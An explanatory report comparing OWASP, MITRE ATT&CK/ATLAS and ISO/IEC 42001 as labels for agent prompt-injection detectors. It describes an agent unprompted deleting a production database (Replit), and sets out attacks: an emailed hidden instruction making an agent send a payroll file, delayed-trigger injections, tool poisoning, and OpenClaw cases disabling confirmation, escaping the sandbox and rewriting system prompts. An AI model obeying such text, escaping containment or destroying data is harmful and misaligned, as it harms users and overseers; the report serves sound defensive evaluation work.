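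In the ASI08 example, which is relevant to anyone buying a detector, the first agent in the chain is a detector that misclassifies harmless traffic as a coordinated attack. The downstream agents act on the alert and isolate parts of the network, so a false positive causes an outage without any attacker. False positives do more damage at firms that automate more of their response to alerts.

In the launch post *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that these risks aren't theoretical. They name a real case for six of the ten entries, including the Copilot attack known as EchoLeak and the Replit deletion. For ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09, they describe the problem without naming a case. The evidence behind the ten entries is therefore uneven, though the four without a named case aren't necessarily unimportant.

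The list builds on an earlier and more detailed OWASP taxonomy, *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, which originally contained fifteen threats numbered T1 to T15. OWASP started from a diagram of an agent's parts, such as its memory, tools and links to other agents, and worked out how someone could attack each part. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), version 1.1, describes the threats as either new or agentic variations of older ones.

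Several of them have obvious counterparts among the ten. T1 (Memory Poisoning) corresponds to ASI06, T2 (Tool Misuse) to ASI02, T3 (Privilege Compromise) to ASI03 and T6 (Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation) to ASI01. But the lists don't match one to one. T4 (Resource Overload) has no entry by that name on the agentic list, and *Agent Threat Landscape*, a trade page from Tech Jacks Solutions, links it to Unbounded Consumption on the LLM list instead. OWASP at first saw no need for a separate supply chain threat because the LLM list already had one, but the agentic Top 10 includes one.

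OWASP updated the taxonomy in December 2025 to align it with the Top 10. Fidelis Security, a vendor, now counts seventeen threats in it, so a product that "covers T1 to T15" may be using the older version. OWASP's AIVSS, a system for scoring the severity of agent vulnerabilities, has another list of ten agent risks, which starts with tool misuse and ends with goal manipulation, so a label such as "OWASP agent risk 1" could mean two different things.

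### Why one event gets several labels

Both lists mix causes, attack paths and consequences. On the LLM list, Excessive Agency is a weakness in how the system is built, Prompt Injection is a way of attacking it, and Sensitive Information Disclosure is the harm that may follow. The theft of the payroll file involves all three, so a single label on the alert would describe only part of it.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of events involving AI agents from 2022 to early September 2026. They found 602 candidates and, after merging duplicates, had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They assigned the ASI codes using written rules that set the minimum evidence for each code.

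Some of the rules help separate one risk from another. ASI02 applies only if the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges, whereas ASI03 requires abuse of credentials, authorisation or inherited privileges. ASI08 requires a fault to spread beyond its origin, and ASI09 requires a person to take the harmful action after relying too much on the agent.

Under these rules, the bookkeeper's case clearly fits ASI01, because the attacker's text redirected the agent. It also fits ASI02, because the agent used its own file search and mail tools within its permissions. Two careful people might still disagree about ASI06, which covers corrupted context that the agent stores or retrieves and that affects its later reasoning. An email in an inbox could count as retrievable context. ASI09 doesn't apply, because the bookkeeper approved nothing.

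Of the 487 records, 451 fell within the scope of OWASP's list. The other 36 were mostly failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI. The 451 records received 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records received more than one. A vendor that detects a single attack can therefore often truthfully attach two labels to it, so a buyer who counts labels will overestimate how many different attacks the product has faced.

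This overlap may also affect OWASP's ranking of the LLM risks. If an injected email makes an agent leak data, the incident could count as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information or both. If the public report describes the leak in detail but the method only vaguely, whoever classifies it may well label it as disclosure. Such choices could partly explain prompt injection's low place in the incident data.

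Kumar and colleagues warn against reading their counts as measures of how common or serious each risk is. The registry contains what people chose to publish, and its largest block of records comes from a single research website. One person made or settled the original labels, and a second could see those labels while checking them, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same ones. For 175 of the in-scope records, the ASI codes come from the rules alone. The researchers acknowledge that they work for a company that sells agent security products.

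The registry is most useful for separating harm from demonstrations of possible harm. Kumar and colleagues count EchoLeak as a demonstration, because researchers showed that the attack worked but nobody documented harm to a customer. The Replit deletion, by contrast, destroyed real data. Their main sample contains 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, and 81 of these (24%) involved actual harm. That percentage is a poor measure of the danger of using an agent, because it depends heavily on how many researchers' demonstrations the registry happens to include.

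They also found 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. For comparison, they examined InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents whose 1,054 test cases all place an attacker's instruction in a tool's response. A vendor that tests its detector only on these cases won't learn whether it would notice an agent that deletes a database unprompted. If the vendor then labels the product with ASI10, Rogue Agents, a buyer should ask for separate tests of that kind of failure.

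### How OWASP labels age

LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition of the LLM list, but it means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. If a security team compares its LLM06 alerts from the two years, the earlier ones might be about an agent that deleted files and the later ones about expensive queries, so a drop in the count would not show that either risk had fallen.

Only LLM01 and LLM02 refer to the same risks in both editions, and the other eight numbers have changed meaning. LLM08 referred to Excessive Agency in an earlier edition, as in OWASP's *LLM08*, then to Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in 2025, and now refers to Hidden Context Exposure. Excessive Agency has moved from LLM08 to LLM06 and then to LLM03.

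Renumbering affects OWASP's own documents. Version 1.1 of its agent threat taxonomy refers readers to LLM03:2025 for supply chain risks, but a reader who drops the year and looks up LLM03 in the current list will find Excessive Agency. The year suffix prevents this confusion only if vendors include it and dashboards display it.

Some risks change scope between editions, so updating the year on a label isn't enough. System Prompt Leakage covered the developer's hidden instructions. Its successor, Hidden Context Exposure, also covers tool definitions, retrieved policy documents and anything else in the model's context that the user can't see. A detector that searches outgoing text for sentences from the system prompt might catch those leaks but miss a leaked tool definition. If the vendor only updates the label, it claims broader coverage for the same software. Prompt Injection keeps its name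 and number, but Invicti reports that it now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video. A detector that reads only text therefore covers less of the 2026 entry than of the 2025 one.

The agentic list has had only one edition, but some of its names changed shortly before publication. In a January 2026 talk, Sotiropoulos's overview slide still showed the release candidate, which listed ASI06 as "Memory & Context Injection". A later slide had the final name, "Memory & Context Poisoning".

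### Ten risks as a starting point

Cisco, which sells AI security products, has criticised the OWASP lists for including only ten risks and giving little detail on how attacks appear in practice. Both points are accurate. A developer can learn from ASI01 that hidden text can redirect an agent, and roughly what to do about it. Someone writing a detection rule needs much more detail, such as which sequence of tool calls would be suspicious and which log would contain it.

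But OWASP wrote the lists mainly to help people decide which risks to deal with first. OWASP (2025) describes the agentic Top 10 as a "clear starting point" for reducing risks, and Sotiropoulos gives "focus" as one of its goals. A much longer list would serve that purpose badly. Hyrum Anderson, a Cisco director who sat on the review board, praised the agentic list as a foundation on which people can "safely anchor" their security attention. His praise is compatible with Cisco's criticism, since a list can direct attention to the right risks without describing them in enough detail for anyone to detect them.

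The criticism applies more strongly to vendors who use the lists to measure detection. Each list has only ten entries, so a vendor needs at most ten narrow rules to claim full coverage. It may need fewer, since a rule that recognises one published EchoLeak email could probably count as covering both ASI01 and ASI02.

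## MITRE: ATT&CK for intrusions and ATLAS for attacks on AI

MITRE's catalogues give people who write detection rules far more usable material than OWASP's ten-item lists. The two that matter most for LLM agents are ATT&CK, which covers intrusions into computer systems in general, and ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which covers attacks that involve AI. MITRE has maintained ATLAS since October 2020.

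A vendor that advertises a "MITRE mapping" may mean ATT&CK or ATLAS. The identifiers usually show which, because ATLAS identifiers start with "AML", as in AML.T0051 for prompt injection, and ATT&CK identifiers don't. MITRE also requires less evidence to add an attack to ATLAS than to ATT&CK, so a "MITRE technique" can be one that intruders use routinely or one that only researchers have carried out.

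### How ATT&CK is built

ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix is a table with 15 columns, one for each tactic. Each column lists the techniques that serve that tactic's goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of the same method. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own matrices, but most agents run on the kinds of system the Enterprise matrix covers. MITRE records procedures by linking a technique to the groups, campaigns and software that have used it. Version 20 lists 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns for enterprise systems.

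MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so an entry is good evidence that attackers use the method. Entries lag behind new attacks, because a method can be added only after somebody has used it and somebody else has noticed and reported it. Many of the public reports on agents that Kumar and colleagues collected describe researchers' demonstrations, so requiring real-world observation leaves out many attacks that plainly work.

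T1684, Social Engineering, shows how tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and procedures relate. Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis*, a commentary on ATT&CK version 19, places it under the tactic Stealth, so the attacker's goal is to avoid notice. The technique is to exploit a person's trust, and its sub-techniques include Impersonation and Email Spoofing. A procedure might be to email the bookkeeper from an address one letter different from the finance director's and ask them to approve a new app that reads the firm's mail.

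Under DET0899, MITRE's suggested detection for T1684, defenders look for a suspicious interaction followed immediately by an unusual action that the user authorises, such as granting an app access to an account. In the bookkeeper's firm, a rule of this kind would have to join the mail log, which records the fake email, to the log of app permissions.

DET0899 is a "detection strategy", a type of entry that MITRE introduced in ATT&CK version 18. Each strategy contains "analytics", which give detection logic for a particular platform. Expert Insights' *MITRE Reveals “Detection Overhaul” In ATT&CK v18* quotes MITRE's Lex Crumpton as saying that the earlier guidance didn't always reflect how defenders work.

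Version 20 of ATT&CK has 703 detection strategies for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, and in version 19 the two totals were equal. Nearly every technique seems to have a strategy, so having one doesn't mean that a technique is easy to detect. A vendor that puts a technique number on its product also hasn't necessarily implemented the strategy MITRE suggests.

The DET0899 pattern resembles the invoice case, in which a suspicious email also led to an unusual action. But no person authorised that action, because the agent used permissions it already had. A vendor might label hidden instructions T1684, reasoning that the email deceived the model much as it might deceive a person. A rule that follows DET0899 would then miss the attack, because it requires an approval and there was none.

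### Where ATT&CK fits an agent attack

Once an attacker controls an agent, much of what follows looks like an ordinary intrusion. ATT&CK's Execution tactic covers running the attacker's commands, Credential Access covers stealing passwords, and Exfiltration covers sending files out. ATT&CK also has techniques for using a stolen access token (T1550.001) and for breaking out of a container, the isolated environment a program runs in (T1611). The computer can log a command whether a person or a model chose it, so existing security tools may detect these steps without detecting that an agent was involved.

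The payroll theft is harder to catch this way because the agent did only what it was allowed to do. ATT&CK has a name for the result, but the system events may look the same as when the bookkeeper asks the agent to send the payroll file to the firm's accountant.

The two cases are different because a sentence in a stranger's email worked as an order, which MITRE did not design ATT&CK to describe. Nor did MITRE design it to describe a false note in an agent's memory or a misleading description of a tool. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, give this gap as the reason for ATLAS. They call traditional security models essential but say these models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

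Recent versions of ATT&CK contain entries on AI, mostly about attackers who use it. According to Hermes Codex, version 19 added T1682 for querying public AI services, for instance to research a target, and T1683 for generating text, audio or video. It also added LAMEHUG, malware that queries an LLM while it runs, and a campaign in which a group directed by China used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out most of an espionage operation. Version 20 added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and techniques that MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled".

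In the espionage campaign, the attacker used the agent, so a detector on the bookkeeper's agent would have had nothing to inspect. T1682 is an even clearer case because an intruder's questions to a public chatbot never pass through the victim's systems. A vendor whose product watches only its customers' agents cannot honestly claim to cover that technique.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK for the purpose it suits, classifying the attacks found in a year of Anthropic's investigations into misuse of AI. The paper argues that the results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates how dangerous they are. This is also a reason for buyers to be careful with technique counts.

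### How version 19 moved the labels

In April 2026, ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which changed the meaning of some identifiers. Hermes Codex reports that Stealth kept the old number, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. Stealth covers hiding from a security tool, and Defense Impairment covers switching it off. An alert labeled TA0005 from March could be about either, but one from May should only be about hiding.

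About 94% of the techniques under the old tactic needed only a new tactic label, but others changed more. MITRE reportedly merged T1562, Impair Defenses, into a new technique, T1685, Disable or Modify Tools. Suppose a vendor's rule that raises an alert when somebody turns off logging of an agent's tool calls is still tagged T1562.001. The rule still works, but a security team that filters alerts by T1685 won't see the alert and may conclude that the product lacks this detection.

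Replacing every old number automatically isn't safe either. Hermes Codex advises teams to review each rule tagged T1562 or T1211 (Exploitation for Defense Evasion). T1211 has a new counterpart, T1687, for attacks that disable defences, and a vendor can only tell which number applies by checking what the rule detects.

Even MITRE's own cross-references are out of date. The July 2026 ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) still lists a tactic called Defense Evasion and links it to TA0005, which is now ATT&CK's ID for Stealth. The file also links two ATLAS techniques to T1211. One is about stealing credentials, so that link looks like a mistake. A vendor that generates ATT&CK labels automatically from ATLAS would copy both problems into its product.

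A version number on the mapping would help customers spot such problems. According to MITRE's *Version History*, main updates raise the major number of an ATT&CK release, while small releases, which typically contain only corrections, raise the minor number. "ATT&CK v20" is therefore precise enough for most purposes.

### What ATLAS adds for agents

MITRE based ATLAS on the same levels as ATT&CK, and 14 of its 16 tactics have a direct counterpart there. The exceptions are AI Model Access (gaining some level of access to a model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on one). Because the tactics overlap so much, a label that names only a tactic barely shows whether the vendor had agents in mind. The techniques are more informative, as the invoice case shows.

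| Step | Tactic | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email brings a hidden instruction into the inbox | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
| The model follows the instruction | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| The agent fetches the payroll file | Collection | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) |
| The agent emails the file to the attacker | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |
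| In a variant, the agent saves the instruction for later sessions | Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (under AML.T0080) |

Four of the five rows rely on entries that didn't exist before autumn 2025. According to its release notes, MITRE added the first techniques for agents in September 2025, having developed them with the security vendor Zenity. They cover poisoning an agent's memory or conversation thread, changing its configuration, stealing credentials from that configuration, and using its tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, so an old label may still exist under the new name.

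MITRE has kept adding techniques to ATLAS, partly through a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. Cunningham and Dotter credit this project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Vendors are well placed to contribute because they see attacks and employ researchers, but some companies help write the entries they later use to label their own products. Zenity, for example, supplied the case study behind AML.T0096, in which malware receives its orders through an AI company's API.

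Some entries are detailed enough to base a test on. AML.T0094, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, describes a way around the kind of defence that David C recommends. If the bookkeeper's agent loses access to private files while it processes a stranger's email and regains it at the next request, the attacker can write the hidden instruction to take effect only when the bookkeeper asks for something else. A vendor that tests only with instructions that take effect immediately will miss this attack.

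The July 2026 release also divides AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, by the part of the tool that the attacker alters. In the first sub-technique, the attacker puts instructions in the tool's description, which the model reads when it chooses a tool. This can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, since the description may contain instructions for using a different one. In the second, the attacker changes the tool's code, for example so that an email tool silently copies every message to an outsider. The third covers tools designed to return malicious text. If a sound tool returns text that somebody else has tampered with, MITRE classifies the attack separately, as AML.T0099.

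A detector that reads tool descriptions might catch the first kind. The second never gives the model a malicious instruction, so the detector can't catch it unless it also examines the code or the outgoing messages. A detector for either kind could carry the label AML.T0110, so a buyer should ask which sub-technique it covers.

ATLAS covers attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI systems. It includes deepfakes and, in AML.T0102, malicious commands that attackers generate with an LLM. MITRE's cited example of AML.T0102 is LAMEHUG, malware that also appears in ATT&CK. MITRE assigns each technique one or more "platforms", one of which is "Agentic AI". Filtering by platform is a quick way to find entries for agents, but it can miss relevant ones. For example, an entry on stolen session cookies is assigned only to "Predictive AI", even though its text mentions agents' control panels.

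### Counting ATLAS techniques

Figures for the size of ATLAS vary because it grows quickly, and each can be right for its own version. MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November 2025, and ThreatConnect gives 97 for version 5.5.0. MITRE (2026) lists 101 in its data for May.

The number of ATLAS techniques rose by about half between September 2025 and May 2026. ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix took two years to grow by 12%, from 203 techniques in version 16 to 227 in version 20. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly and labels each version by year and month, such as "2026.07", instead of using numbers like "5.0.0". A vendor that updates its ATLAS labels once a year will fall far behind between updates.

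### Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each ATLAS technique a maturity rating. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in another demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

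Only ATLAS's top rating comes close to ATT&CK's standard of evidence. If a vendor claims to detect twenty MITRE techniques, and all of them are ATLAS techniques rated Feasible, those techniques may never have been used in an attack outside a laboratory.

A technique's rating may not apply to all of its sub-techniques. Tool poisoning (AML.T0110) is rated Realized as a whole, but the only sub-technique with that rating is altered code, for which MITRE cites a report by the security company Koi on a backdoored email tool. Malicious descriptions are rated Demonstrated, and malicious responses only Feasible. A vendor whose product checks only descriptions could therefore truthfully say that it addresses a Realized technique, even though the attack in MITRE's cited case used altered code.

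A rating records what people have reported so far, not how difficult or likely an attack is. Returning malicious text from a tool is probably no harder than writing a malicious description, even though the two are rated differently. Ratings can also change within months. MITRE rated the use of an agent's tools to destroy data as Demonstrated in February 2026 and as Realized by July. Buyers could reasonably ask for tests of the Realized techniques first, but they shouldn't assume the others are unlikely.

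### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands, handle files and send messages on its user's behalf without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) examined four cases from a ten-day period in January and February and mapped them to ATLAS.

In the first, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from the configuration file, and gained full control of the container the agent ran in by typing into the chat window.

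The second case involved a "skill", an add-on that users download from a shared registry. Researchers published one with a hidden malicious prompt that led to code running on the user's computer. They exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

In the third, the attack needed only one click on a malicious link. The web page connected to the user's OpenClaw program and changed the configuration so that the agent no longer asked for confirmation. It then escaped the restricted environment and ran commands on the computer itself.

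The fourth case is the most similar to the bookkeeper's. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put an indirect prompt injection in a web page. The injection imitated the special markers that OpenClaw used to control its model. The model called a tool that could run any command, and the resulting script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts. From then on, the agent followed instructions from a remote server.

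MITRE found that direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration came up most often. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes such techniques as chokepoints that adversaries rely on. The idea is sound because blocking a step that many attacks share can stop several at once.

But four cases, all produced by researchers, are weak evidence of which techniques are most likely. Researchers look for new and impressive attacks, while criminals may prefer whatever takes the least effort. The investigation shows that these attack chains work against one popular agent and how their steps depend on each other, but not how often anyone uses them.

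MITRE also describes seven new techniques as "unique to OpenClaw", which is too narrow. One technique in the investigation, Escape to Host, has a long-standing counterpart in ATT&CK, and its ATLAS entry applies to containers in general. Most of the underlying weaknesses are general too. For instance, any agent is vulnerable if it stores web page text, user commands and skill output in the same memory, as OpenClaw did, without recording how far to trust each one.

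For each technique, the investigation lists measures that could reduce the risk, such as asking a person to approve sensitive actions or keeping the agent from using tools on untrusted data. For changes to the agent's configuration, one of the supposed chokepoints, the entry was "Still Under Investigation", so MITRE had named the technique but not yet recommended a measure against it.

### Attacks that pass between agents

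In October 2025 MITRE added a tactic to ATLAS called *Lateral Movement*, in which attackers move from one system to another. Its definition mentions agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

The techniques most clearly linked to this tactic involve stolen passwords and access tokens, which an attacker uses to log in to another system. Agents can also pass an attack on without any theft. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent summarises the supplier's email for a second agent that makes payments, and the summary repeats the hidden instruction. An analyst could label this indirect prompt injection, but the label wouldn't show that the attack had spread from one agent to another. None of the entries from AML.T0085 to AML.T0115, which include most of the recent additions for agents, is specifically about forged or altered messages between agents.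 OWASP has a category for them, ASI07.

A new ATLAS entry would give the attack a name, but defenders would still have to detect it. AML.T0108 covers attackers who use a victim's agent to receive and carry out their orders, as in the HiddenLayer case. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures that links attacks to the files, messages and other digital objects they involve. MITRE's *AI Agent*, the D3FEND page for this technique, lists no such objects yet, and MITRE asks readers to contribute.

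## ISO/IEC 42001: requirements for an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its own AI, whereas MITRE's catalogues describe what attackers do. The standard, *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a sole trader to a government authority. In March 2026 the European standards organisation CEN approved it unchanged as a European Standard, and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it. Companies can still choose whether to follow the standard.

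### What the organisation has to do

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the mandatory requirements. Gierl's *ISO 42001* (2026) notes that they follow the same Plan-Do-Check-Act logic as ISO's other management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An organisation plans its work, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm adopts the standard. It first sets the scope of its AI management system, meaning the activities and AI systems that the requirements will cover. It also has to determine its role in relation to those systems, a requirement that Gierl considers unusual among ISO's standards. The firm uses an agent that somebody else built, so some requirements and controls will apply to it differently than to the developer. Top management then writes an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities.

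The firm then carries out an AI risk assessment. It identifies risks to its AI objectives, estimates their consequences and, where applicable, their realistic likelihood, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". The likelihood of an attack through hidden instructions in email is harder to estimate than its consequences, because public incident records don't show how common such attacks are.

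The firm must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, which covers the system's effects on individuals, groups and societies, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. In this assessment, the theft of the payroll file counts as harm to the employees whose details leaked, even if the firm loses no money.

In risk treatment, the firm decides what to do about each risk. It might cut off the agent's access to the payroll file, buy a detector or do both. Designated managers approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. They could leave the agent as it is, and the firm might still conform to the standard if its own risk criteria allow this.

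The firm then monitors the results, conducts internal audits and presents the findings to top management for review. If it finds a nonconformity (an unfulfilled requirement), it must take corrective action against the cause.

A successful attack isn't automatically a nonconformity. If the firm followed its plan and an attacker still stole its payroll file, an auditor may find no fault with the process, although the next risk assessment should take the theft into account. But if the plan requires somebody to review every alert within a day and nobody does, that is a nonconformity even if every alert was false.

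### How the firm chooses and justifies controls

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10, according to SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from a software vendor. A firm doesn't have to adopt all of them. Under clause 6.1.3, it works out which controls its risk treatment needs, then checks them against Annex A to make sure it hasn't left out a necessary one. ISO/IEC states that the annex is not exhaustive and that firms can design their own controls or take them from elsewhere. The bookkeeper's firm could add least privilege (AC-6) from NIST's SP 800-53.

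The firm records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and the reasons for including or excluding controls. SureCloud gives the example of a control that is critical for a bank's credit decisions but out of scope for a team that uses AI only to search internal documents. It adds that auditors examine the statement closely and will report an exclusion without a credible reason.

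A statement of applicability gives a buyer more information than an "ISO/IEC 42001" label because it lists the controls the organisation says it needs and why. But the entry for monitoring may contain only a statement that the organisation monitors its agents. The buyer would have to ask which events it monitors and how it knows that the monitoring works.

### The controls closest to a detector

Three of the controls in Annex A have an obvious connection with detection.

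| Control | What the organisation does | What a detector could supply |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.6, AI system operation and monitoring | Defines and documents what the system needs to keep running, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Alerts about suspicious behaviour |
| A.6.2.8, AI system recording of event logs | Decides at which stages of the system's life to keep event logs, with use as the minimum | Records of messages, tool calls and blocked actions |
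| A.8.4, Communication of incidents | Documents a plan for telling the system's users about incidents | The time and details of a suspected attack |

Some labels use a B prefix for these numbers, as in B.6.2.6. Annex B, which contains guidance on implementing the controls, uses the same numbering. NIST cites the B numbers in its crosswalk between the AI RMF and the final draft of the standard.

Secondary sources don't reliably reproduce the wording of the controls. Aviso Consultancy's *AI system operation and monitoring* has "should define and document" for A.6.2.6, while its pages *AI system recording of event logs* and *Communication of incidents* have "shall" for the other two controls. In ISO's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so anyone who writes A.6.2.6 into a contract should copy it from the published standard.

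A.6.2.8, the control on event logs, leaves the organisation a lot of freedom and doesn't by itself list what to record about an agent's actions. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is more specific. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on using agents' logs as evidence, quotes the OWASP requirement that audit logs capture the approver, time, parameters and outcome of security-critical actions that an agent takes proactively. An assessor could check the log entry for the payroll email against that list and would find that nobody had approved it. ISO/IEC 24970, a separate standard on AI system logging, may eventually supply more detail, but VDE, a German electrotechnical association, describes it as still under development.

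The control on incidents covers only communication with the system's users, which is narrower than its title suggests. In the payroll case, the user is the bookkeeper. The employees whose data leaked may never have used the agent, so the firm needs other procedures for notifying them, as data protection law may require.

### The organisation brings its own list of threats

ISO/IEC 42001 offers a way to manage AI risks across an organisation and doesn't look at the details of specific applications, according to Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*. The standard has no catalogue of attacks. The closest it comes is Annex C, which spends about three pages on possible objectives and sources of risk, but the annex is informative, so it contains no requirements. No clause requires organisations to determine whether prompt injection is a relevant issue, although clause 4.1 requires them to do so for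 climate change.

This was a reasonable choice for a standard that has to suit hospitals and banks as well as software companies, and that ISO may not revise for years. A fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date, given how fast ATLAS grows.

The organisation therefore has to find its threats elsewhere. The bookkeeper's firm could start with OWASP's ten agent risks and use ATLAS to work out how an attacker might bring each one about. It could then follow ISO/IEC 42001 to assess each threat, assign it an owner, decide how to treat it and review the decision later. If the firm's list omits indirect prompt injection, the firm can complete every step carefully without considering the attack that took its payroll file. A knowledgeable auditor might question whether such an assessment is "valid".

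Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that threats to web systems built on LLMs change faster than those NIST's and ISO's security standards were written for, and need stronger measures specific to LLMs. Zhou and colleagues compared Annex A with six security goals, including the confidentiality of user data and the integrity of a model's behaviour. They concluded that, apart from accountability, the annex's controls address these goals only at the level of the management system.

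ISO and IEC cover attacks in a separate document, ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. Because it is guidance, it contains no requirements that an auditor could certify a product against. It was still a draft in 2025, so a vendor that cites it should specify the draft or edition.

### Why a detector cannot comply

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations, so a detector's vendor and its customer can each comply with the standard, but the detector itself can't. The requirements include having top management approve a policy, accepting residual risks and holding management reviews, which software can't do.

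ISO/IEC 42001 allows a management system to cover only part of a company, so a buyer should read the scope of a vendor's certificate. The certificate might cover the vendor's customer support chatbot and exclude the team that builds the detector.

A detector can supply evidence for its customer's audit. Sprinto's *ISO 42001 AI incident management*, a vendor's guide, describes an incident register that lists each incident's affected system, detection method, severity and status. For selected incidents, auditors may ask for the full file, with logs, decisions, approvals and follow-up actions. A detector can fill in the first part of this file automatically, but people have to supply most of the rest, such as a manager's reasons for closing a case.

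*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which draws partly on the guidance in Annex B, recommends that organisations control access to monitoring records and store them so that unauthorised changes are detectable. This is especially important for agents. If the bookkeeper's agent can write to the folder that contains its logs, an attacker who hijacks it may be able to delete the evidence. The paper also recommends rules for prioritising alerts and removing duplicates, so that the volume doesn't overwhelm the people who read them.

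An auditor who samples the incident register sees only attacks that somebody noticed. If a detector flagged only one attack in ten, the firm could handle every recorded case perfectly and still miss most attacks. The sample is good evidence of how the firm responds to alerts, but almost no evidence of recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags.

A firm can give the auditor better evidence if it tests the detector itself. Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to plan how it will evaluate the effectiveness of its actions against risks. The bookkeeper's firm could plan a quarterly test in which it plants fifty malicious emails and records how many the detector flags. The auditor could then examine the test and its results, and check what the firm did about the emails that got through. The standard leaves the method and the pass mark to the firm, so another firm might choose a much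 weaker check, such as confirming that the detector is switched on.

If the detector uses an LLM, it is also an AI system, so a customer whose management system covers it has to assess its risks.

### Who audits, and how often

ISO and IEC write standards but don't issue certificates. Independent certification bodies, such as BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV, audit organisations for a fee. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assess whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. A company can claim to follow the standard without an outside audit, so a buyer should ask who issued the certificate and which body accredited the issuer.

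Auditors check the organisation against clauses 4 to 10 and the controls in its statement of applicability. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, the first audit has two stages. The auditors first review the organisation's documents and readiness, then check whether it works as the documents describe. They return for a surveillance audit at least once a year, and the organisation needs a recertification audit every three years to keep its certificate.

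ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems, including requirements for auditor competence. This should make certificates more consistent, because an auditor whose experience is only in factories may not know what to ask about an agent's tool permissions. The standard applies to certification bodies, so a vendor would be wrong to label a detector "ISO/IEC 42006".

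A developer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon, but because audits are annual, the auditors may not look at it for eleven months. Until then, the firm depends on its own staff to notice the change and reassess the risk.

### What a certificate is worth

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that detecting a threat doesn't help if nobody acts on the alert. A detector might correctly flag the supplier's email but send the alert to an employee who has left the firm. OWASP's lists and ATLAS can't prevent this, because they place no duties on the firm. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to assign responsibilities, keep records and correct the causes of nonconformities, and an outsider checks at least once a year that it still does. These duties remain even if the only person who understood the detector leaves. The standard also covers failures that involve no attacker, which NIST's attack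 taxonomy excludes.

An outside audit also makes it harder for a company to deceive itself. A manager who has to write down why the firm doesn't need a control, and defend that reason to an auditor, may realise that there is no reason to leave the control out. Certification bodies have an incentive to please the clients who pay them, though accreditation is meant to limit the effect of that incentive.

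The main objection is that the certificate covers a firm's management process, and a firm with a well-managed process can still build or buy an insecure product. ISO/IEC more or less concedes this in its definition of a control, which notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". ISO/IEC (2023) advertises benefits including traceability, reliability and lower costs, but not resistance to attack. A certified firm may also have knowingly accepted the risk that worries its customers.

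The objection is correct, but it applies more to reading the certificate as a test result than to the standard itself. Suppose a buyer must choose between a certified vendor that won't share test results and an uncertified one whose detector caught 45 of 50 planted emails in an independent test. The second vendor has given much better evidence that its detector will catch the next malicious email. The certificate might be the better guide to whether the first vendor will investigate attacks its customers report and still be correcting its detector in two years.

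## Two incidents classified under all four frameworks

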